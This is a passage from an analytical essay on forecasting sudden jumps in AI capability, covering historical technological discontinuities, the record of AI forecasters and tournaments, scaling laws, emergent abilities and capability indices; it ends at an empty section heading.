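Physicists had a better basis for forecasting the size of the jump than the trend. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the jump was so big because nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones, with a wide gap between the strongest chemical source and the weakest nuclear one. Anyone who knew this could expect a working nuclear explosive to be far more powerful than TNT, but they couldn't easily tell whether one would work, or when. Rutherford and Fermi both misjudged this. Leading physicists surveyed in 1933, when Rutherford dismissed atomic power, would probably not have predicted the bomb, even though Szilard was about to have the central idea.

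In this case the size of the jump was easier to foresee than its date, because physicists understood the mechanism well enough to calculate how large a successful explosion would be. With fat-tailed events, size is usually harder to foresee than timing. The physicists couldn't calculate how many people such weapons would kill, because that depended on decisions governments hadn't yet made.

The superconductor jump surprised experts in the field. Physicists thought the standard theory, developed in 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers who had turned from metal alloys to ceramics found a material that superconducted at around that limit. The material was the surprise, since the temperature was only modestly ahead of the trend. YBCO, discovered the next year, superconducts at more than 90 kelvin.

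Before 1986, a forecaster who trusted either the trend or the theory would have given YBCO almost no chance. People had imagined warmer superconductors, so YBCO belongs with the events that Aven describes as judged too improbable to believe in. For about a year afterwards, an alert observer could have noticed that the theory's supposed limit no longer held and that a family of related ceramics remained to be tried. That is enough time to start a quick precaution, but not to finish one that takes several years.

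### What happened after the jumps

Jumps tend to come with a change in the rate of progress. Grace found that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For superconductors, the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. She infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

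The link between jumps and lasting changes of pace results partly from the method, which kept the old rate of progress after a single early result. When a trend suddenly accelerates and its records are far apart, the first record of the fast period will therefore usually register as a jump. The trends contained 88 jumps in total, so many came without any lasting change of pace. Still, a planner who assumes that progress will return to its old speed after a jump seems to be taking a risk.

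Fast progress can also stop. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres high, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that the record for superconductors at normal pressure stood at 133 kelvin from 1993 until physicists in Houston reached 151 kelvin in 2026. A forecast that extrapolated the pace of the late 1980s would have been far too high by 2000.

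### Image recognition and chess

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

The first is image recognition. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, and its success persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other program in the contest's first three years mislabelled at least 25%. Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend.

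But that trend consisted of two years of results. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 26% in 2011. If errors fall in a straight line by about 2.5 percentage points a year, a ten-year jump would have taken the error rate to roughly zero, so almost no result could have qualified. The researchers also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which leave more room for a jump, and still found none above ten years, though two years of data are very little to extrapolate from.

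The chess record is much better. It covers the ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018, and it is so smooth that the largest departure from the trend, of four or five years, stands out on the graph. During the period covered, computers went from losing to strong human players to beating the world champion. People who followed the ratings could anticipate this, but it seemed sudden to those who only heard about the 1997 match. Critics of the search for discontinuities similarly argue that a smooth trend watched by a few specialists does little to help everyone else prepare, because most people change their plans only when the effects of a technology arrive.

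Two AI trends are too few to establish that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies. Just under half of the 38 trends had no jump of any kind, so two chosen at random would both be jump-free about 22% of the time. The two AI trends also each measure one narrow skill on a scale that existed beforehand. They show that an advance can be important without being a large discontinuity, but not how a more general ability would arrive. Both records end before the language models whose test scores now supply most of the evidence on this question.

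### From technology in general to AI

In a separate assessment published in February 2018 and last updated in May 2020, AI Impacts asked whether there is special reason to expect a large jump around the development of AGI. It found none of the arguments convincing, but called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

One argument for expecting a jump is that AI could speed up AI research, so that each advance makes the next one come faster. AI Impacts answered that such feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, but said that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its mind. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, and that AI capability will jump when somebody finds it. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things before, usually without a jump.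 A third argument is that once developers have one AGI system, they can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts thought this would only magnify a jump that had some other cause, since developers would also have run many copies of the slightly worse system before it.

The assessment was more dismissive than the historical data now justify. It relies on an "extremely low base rate" of jumps and still uses a count of only about five verified cases, made before the investigation was complete. After finishing the larger study, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

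The historical cases also strengthen an argument that AI Impacts rejected. In its example, nobody may use a self-driving car until it is safe in all conditions. By then the car might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve abruptly when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, this mechanism can't produce many of them. But the same mechanism was behind two of the ten events on Grace's list, the transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile. In both, a new machine improved for years on one measure while a shortcoming on another kept it out of use. An AI system that is excellent at most parts of a job but unreliable at one could follow the same course. AI Impacts also replies that people can combine a partly capable machine with human work, which spreads out the gains.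 This is true of many jobs, but not of those in which a person would slow the machine down.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking fifty technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. Assuming that closer study would confirm a third of those as large and robust, he estimated that four in fifty technologies, or roughly 10%, had such a jump. Technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to have it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He rounded this to a 1% chance a year for technologies that have a jump at some point, then multiplied by the 10% to get about 0.1% a year for technologies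 in general.

This matches AI Impacts' average, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Sempere classified technologies using quick personal judgements and reduced 12 big jumps to four by assumption. He also counted whole technologies, such as aviation, which contain many separate trends. His estimate is mainly useful for showing that a less biased list still produced a fair number of jumps.

For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if one is going to happen, a 2% chance of it each year. He described the adjustment as unprincipled and likely to change with more thought. These estimates imply about a 5.5% chance of a jump over ten years, compared with 1% at the general rate. A defence that costs 50 and averts a loss of 1,000 breaks even at a 5% chance, so whether it is worth building depends on which of the two figures a planner uses.

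Both calculations concern a single trend or technology, but a government has reason to worry about many AI abilities at once, such as finding software flaws, designing pathogens and persuading voters. If it tracked fifty abilities, each with an independent 0.1% chance per year of a large jump, the chance of at least one jump within ten years would be about 39%. Real AI abilities aren't independent, because one new model can improve many of them together. This makes a jump in any given decade less likely, but when one comes, several defences may have to be ready at the same time.

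## The track record of AI forecasters

Base rates from the history of technology give planners only a rough idea of how likely a large jump in AI is. People who follow AI closely might do better, and since 2022 several groups have collected enough dated forecasts to test this. Anyone can check a forecast of December's best test score in January, but nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035. Comparing that date with the one the same person gave last year shows whether they changed their mind, but not which date was more accurate.

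### The 2022 tournament

The tournament in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction also had many questions with nearer deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran it in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject specialists, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved in four tests.

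| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts every time.

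An event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad miss alone proves little. Four such misses are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 2 in 1,000 on the experts'. But all four depended on much the same progress in language models. If they were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The tournament is therefore good evidence that both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but it is closer to one test of their judgement than to four.

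The Olympiad result was also less sudden than the figures from 2022 suggest. A Google DeepMind system had come within a point of gold in July 2024. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had reached gold yet but called the existing baseline high. Forecasters at Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a stricter question, since the winning system had to be open-source, but their median in February 2025 was still April 2026. People who kept forecasting had plenty of warning by then, but a government that needed three years to prepare for AI this good at mathematics would have had to rely on the 2022 figures.

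The tournament's participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

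Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend. The institute says the rules did well because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI tests, so these results don't show that planners can do without AI forecasts. Planners can reasonably ask any forecaster who departs from a trend line to explain why.

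### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started a three-year panel that surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings of imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies.

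Some of the panel's forecasts soon proved too conservative. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected for another five years.

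The apparent jump of several years rests on a small test. According to a comment below the article, 33% meant solving 5 problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to that total. A model that solves a third of such problems on average could easily solve three or seven out of 15 by luck. The experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the size of their error is uncertain.

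The panel also forecast time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast with more than seven months remaining. The question stays open until the end of 2026, but the forecasts look too low unless progress nearly stops.

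The experts' forecasts also imply very different rates of progress. They expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, a doubling roughly every seven months. But their median date for eight hours was 2030, which implies that the next doublings would take roughly three years each. This time the superforecasters gave the earlier date, 2028. The medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe a path that any one panelist expected. Still, a planner who used the experts' date for eight-hour tasks would be assuming a sharp slowdown that these forecasts alone don't justify.

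### Errors in both directions

Forecasters drawn from the AI world did better over one year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Many were fairly new to the profession, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

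| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
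| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five forecasts of test scores were almost exact, and one was too high. The largest error among the five was on Cybench, the test most relevant to the government worried about its power stations. Some forecasters had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Others thought the test was hard and didn't look at the trend.

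Forecasters did worse on wider effects than on test scores. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had better data to extrapolate for the tests. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training. Forecasts of test scores are therefore hard to apply to a defence ministry's questions, which are about what people will do with the models.

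The scenario AI 2027, on the other hand, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. Early in 2026, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, and his colleagues graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimated the pace of progress on each measure and found that, overall, it was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They inferred that at that pace, the rapid takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slows.

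The 65% depends on how the graders combined the measures. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first. A plain average of the fifteen gives 75% and the median gives 84%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70% to 90%. But the graders had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power from the calculation, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that progress sped up. Progress generally lagged the scenario, but one of the graders wrote in a reply at Second Thoughts, a blog that had discussed the grading, that revenue was running ahead of it.

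The scenario's other predictions had a mixed record too. The leading American company was predicted to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimated a lead of no more than two months. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one by mid-2026. The predicted gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was close to an estimate of seven. The graders have a stake in the outcome, but they published their figures in a spreadsheet for others to check.

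A scenario also can't be given a Brier score, because it doesn't include probabilities. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was a year later and Lifland's was 2031. Progress at two thirds of the scenario's pace therefore counts against the scenario, but not necessarily against what they believed when they published it.

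Bolder predictions for 2025 failed. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It marks as false a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. The programmer Victor Taelin would have lost the large bet he was willing to make that his own company would have AGI by the end of the year. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could. In early 2026, the errors were again underestimates. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of software time horizons that its author thought was clearly too low by early March.

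Vaguer predictions leave more to the grader's judgment. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) covers ten forecasts that its authors made in 2025 and graded themselves. They counted two hits, three misses and five "partials", and they advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion. The success rate would be 70% if all five partials counted as hits and 20% if none did.

### How the dates for AGI have moved

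Kokotajlo and Lifland are among the few forecasters who have published their median AGI arrival dates over several years. The figures below, except for the last row, come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They refer to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
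|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first seven months) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are reconstructed from the probability he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Even with those caveats, his median moved forty years closer in under three years, and Lifland's nearly thirty years closer between 2021 and 2025. Both medians then moved later for most of a year, and earlier again in 2026.

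A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later even if their opinion hasn't changed. If they think AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, their median stays the same number of years away, so the date moves a year later every year. Kokotajlo's median moved more than three years later between January 2025 and January 2026, so he had also changed his mind. Lifland attributed the shift in his own median in mid-2025 to corrections in the group's model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

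The reversal in 2026 followed faster progress in programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He concluded from new METR data that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, that second change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, although all that changed was his judgement about what the measurement means.

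One wrong input can greatly change a forecast date. Comments on the AI 2027 grading quote a retrospective on an older model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when AI training would use enough computation to produce transformative AI. Cotra had been close on company spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while the retrospective estimates 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. She had relied on research on algorithms for AlexNet's task, where the easy improvements had already been made.

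Larger groups have revised their dates in much the same way. In 2020 Metaculus forecasters typically expected AGI in about fifty years. By the end of 2024 their median was 2031. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), the median was 2033 by February 2026, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2029. Some of the probability in a crowd forecast may come from people who no longer check it. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters had a median of June 2026 for the open-source Olympiad gold, but a quarter of their probability still lay before a date in March 2025, months earlier.

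AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2022, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, after a year of rapid progress, that date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. But when AI Impacts asked the 2023 group when every human occupation would become fully automatable, they answered 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the wording changed the forecast by 69 years, far more than the year of progress did.

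The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median date of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI, defined as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, with a limit on its running costs. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentile dates were 2039 and 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 25% chance of arrival by 2039 gives roughly a 20% chance overall by that year. The question is resolved by whether most panelists agree that AGI exists, and asking people to predict a panel's opinion causes problems. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its reporting of an earlier question with a similar framing.

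A 20% chance by 2039 may already be enough to justify a government starting a slow project, as Ord argues from wide intervals like these. The medians have also moved, which is another reason for caution. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, from 2027 to after 2050, contains every median he has given since early 2020, except perhaps the one for 2050. Someone who had planned around any one of those medians would have had to change the plan several times.

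### Evidence on forecasts over decades

So far, accuracy over a year or two hasn't shown whose distant forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One reason may be that the two camps agree about test scores. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how much can be inferred from a high score, so next year's scores can't settle their argument.

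The closest evidence on long-range forecasting comes from world politics. Tetlock and three colleagues scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. They chose national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons because these rarely change, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. So expertise can still improve forecasts decades ahead in some fields. AI is harder to forecast because a forecaster can't do well simply by expecting little to change.

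So far, only early forecasts of AGI can have been proven wrong. Taelin's has failed, but a forecast of 2050 can't have failed yet unless people agree that AGI has already arrived. More early forecasts will soon reach their dates. Anthropic expected what it calls powerful AI, roughly a system with the intellect of a Nobel laureate in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* restates this forecast precisely enough to check and gives it about a 6% chance. If the date passes without such a system, that will count against Anthropic's forecast, but it will be little help in judging whether a median of 2030 is more accurate than one of 2050.

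Another batch of questions from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be another bad result for the superforecasters, though it would reflect the same underlying progress as the four tests they have already misjudged.

### Whether anyone forecast a jump

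A forecaster can correctly predict a high score by extending a steep trend, without having predicted a jump. The scored questions described here all asked what level AI would reach by a given date or when it would reach a given level, not how likely a single new model was to be years ahead of the trend. The AI Digest's organisers first listed 2% as the best score on FrontierMath and later added that OpenAI's model o3 had reached 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost perfect, but it does not show whether anyone had expected one model to raise the best score twelvefold.

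Forecasters also tend to smooth out jumps after they happen, which is reasonable when estimating a long-term rate. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used surveys of Anthropic's staff about how much AI speeds up their programming. The raw answers suggested that the gain was doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

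The simplest version of the group's model shows what such an extrapolation can and can't do. It takes the current speed-up from AI, subtracts 1, and lets the remainder double at a fixed rate until programmers work 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for an automated coder. He puts the current speed-up at 2, so the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

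From August 2026, that leads to about May 2028. If the current speed-up is only 1.04, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, the remainder starts at 0.04 and the same calculation gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. If the speed-up is already 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated, and doubles every 3.5 months, the date is May 2027. Whatever the inputs, the model projects a smooth curve. The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. But all three methods extend recent trends, so a sudden break would make all three inaccurate.

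AI 2027 comes closest to forecasting a jump. In the scenario, AI takes over the work of AI research, and progress then speeds up so much that full automation of programming leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast gives a mechanism and an approximate date, which is more than Szilard's contemporaries could offer for the atomic bomb. But the predictions graded so far cover only the period before the acceleration, when the scenario and a simple extrapolation of trends predict similar things. The forecast could be accurate for 2025 and 2026 but wrong about the acceleration, or it could overestimate progress in those years and still be right that the acceleration will come.

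The group's forecasts of acceleration may also become harder to score. Since August 2026, its forecasts have applied only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development down, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast dates were right by comparing them with when the events happen.

Organisers could score forecasts of jumps directly by asking, for each of many measures, how likely a model is to beat the existing trend by a stated number of years. Sempere's adjusted estimate for AI implies that each trend has about a 0.6% chance per year of one of the largest jumps, so organisers tracking fifty independent measures would see one roughly every three years. Questions about jumps of two or three years' progress would probably produce a usable record sooner, and jumps of that size already matter for a defence that takes two years to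 put in place.

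## Measurements of AI models: smooth trends and sudden jumps

To judge how far a new AI model is ahead of the trend, people usually track how well models predict text, their combined score on many tests, or the length of the tasks they can finish. These general measures have mostly changed smoothly, even in years when particular abilities appeared within months.

### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training text and computation.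 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a refined formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the paper's own model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81.

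Forecasts of a model's loss can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. But a drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 only means that the typical probability of the right token rises from about 14% to 16%, and nobody can work out from that whether the model could hack into a power station. OpenAI also managed to predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems. Other skills were harder to predict. For example, larger models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

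### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes how overall performance improved smoothly as models grew, but specific skills could appear abruptly. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

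Later that year, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On these tasks, scores stayed close to chance up to a certain model size and then climbed, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the climb.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the abruptness came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. By asking many more questions, they also found that small models occasionally got arithmetic right, but too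 rarely for a short test to detect.

A task with many steps shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that it has 30 steps and that one mistake ruins it:

success on the task = (success at each step)^30

If success at each step rises from 90% to 99%, success on the whole task rises from about 4% to 74%. The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on the 30-step task |
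|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | practically zero |
| 2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 47% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 69% |

The trend in the middle column is perfectly regular. But someone who ran the whole task fifty times in the second year would have had a 94% chance of seeing no successes, and might have concluded that AI couldn't do it. By measuring single steps instead, they could have worked out the fifth year's figure three years early.

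For some hazards the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, even though Schaeffer and colleagues had a good point about the cause of the jumps. An intruder who completes only 27 of the 30 steps in an attack on a power station causes no blackout. For fraudulent emails, partial credit is a better guide to the harm, because each small improvement in the writing brings in a little more money.

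The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If a model that gets 90% of steps right caught and repaired half of its mistakes, it would do as well as one that gets 95% right, and would finish the task 21% of the time instead of 4%. The calculation also requires testers to know what the steps are. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that nobody trained a model to have. An ability that nobody has thought of is closer to Taleb's black swans, because nobody can test its steps.

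### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers have since tried to forecast particular abilities. One survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a method by Chen and colleagues, who predict a model's loss and use it to predict the model's test scores. Snell and colleagues take models that are too small to do a task and give them extra training on examples of it. The ability then appears at a smaller size than usual, and they use the size of this shift to estimate how large a model must be to do the task without the extra training. The survey reports a gain over older methods of up to four times, which Snell's team measured in training computation. It also reports that models trained on better text acquired abilities earlier, so a forecast based on size alone can predict an ability later than it actually appears.

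Chance also makes jumps harder to forecast. In experiments reported in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models with different random starting values abruptly learned tasks such as copying a string, but at different points in their training. The ability appeared when the model learned a suitable attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens it draws on. Transplanting a finished pattern into an earlier version of the model made the ability appear early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often, but two developers with identical plans could still get the same ability at different times.

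Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tracked when each formed a component that looks back one token, which models need before they can continue a repeated sequence. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. In a second experiment, however, it also formed in all ten models that Howe had kept from gaining the ability, producing ten false alarms. A stricter rule that also required other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

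In a large training run that lasts three months, 15% is about two weeks. That gives a developer time to pause the run or tighten security, but it doesn't help a government that needs three years to prepare a defence. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose building blocks are known, and researchers don't yet know the building blocks of finding software flaws or designing pathogens. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says future research may achieve the more general aim of finding the level of loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear.

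### The same progress on different tests

Random differences between single abilities partly cancel out when many tests are combined. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula from educational testing, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope from test scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

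The best models have gained 14 or 15 points a year on this index since 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning gained only 6 points a year. Over two years, the best models would gain 28 points at these rates and models without reasoning would gain 12, so a forecaster who didn't expect the new method would have predicted much too small a gain.

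Even if the index rises steadily, scores on individual tests don't. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, so the same gain takes about 35 points. At 14 points a year, that gain takes eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

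Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles. It consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that Anthropic model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for OpenAI's new model in September. The 62.7% is the figure comparable with the earlier scores. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, but with surrounding software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

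By Epoch AI's formula, going from 0.5% to 62.7% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope takes about 28 index points, or two years of progress at the usual rate. This jump took six months, in which the index would normally rise by about 7 points. Either ARC-AGI-3 is about four times as steep as the older puzzles, or models improved at this kind of task much faster than in general. Nobody could have known in March which was true, because scores so close to zero contain almost no information about the slope. For similar reasons, Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

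### Time horizons

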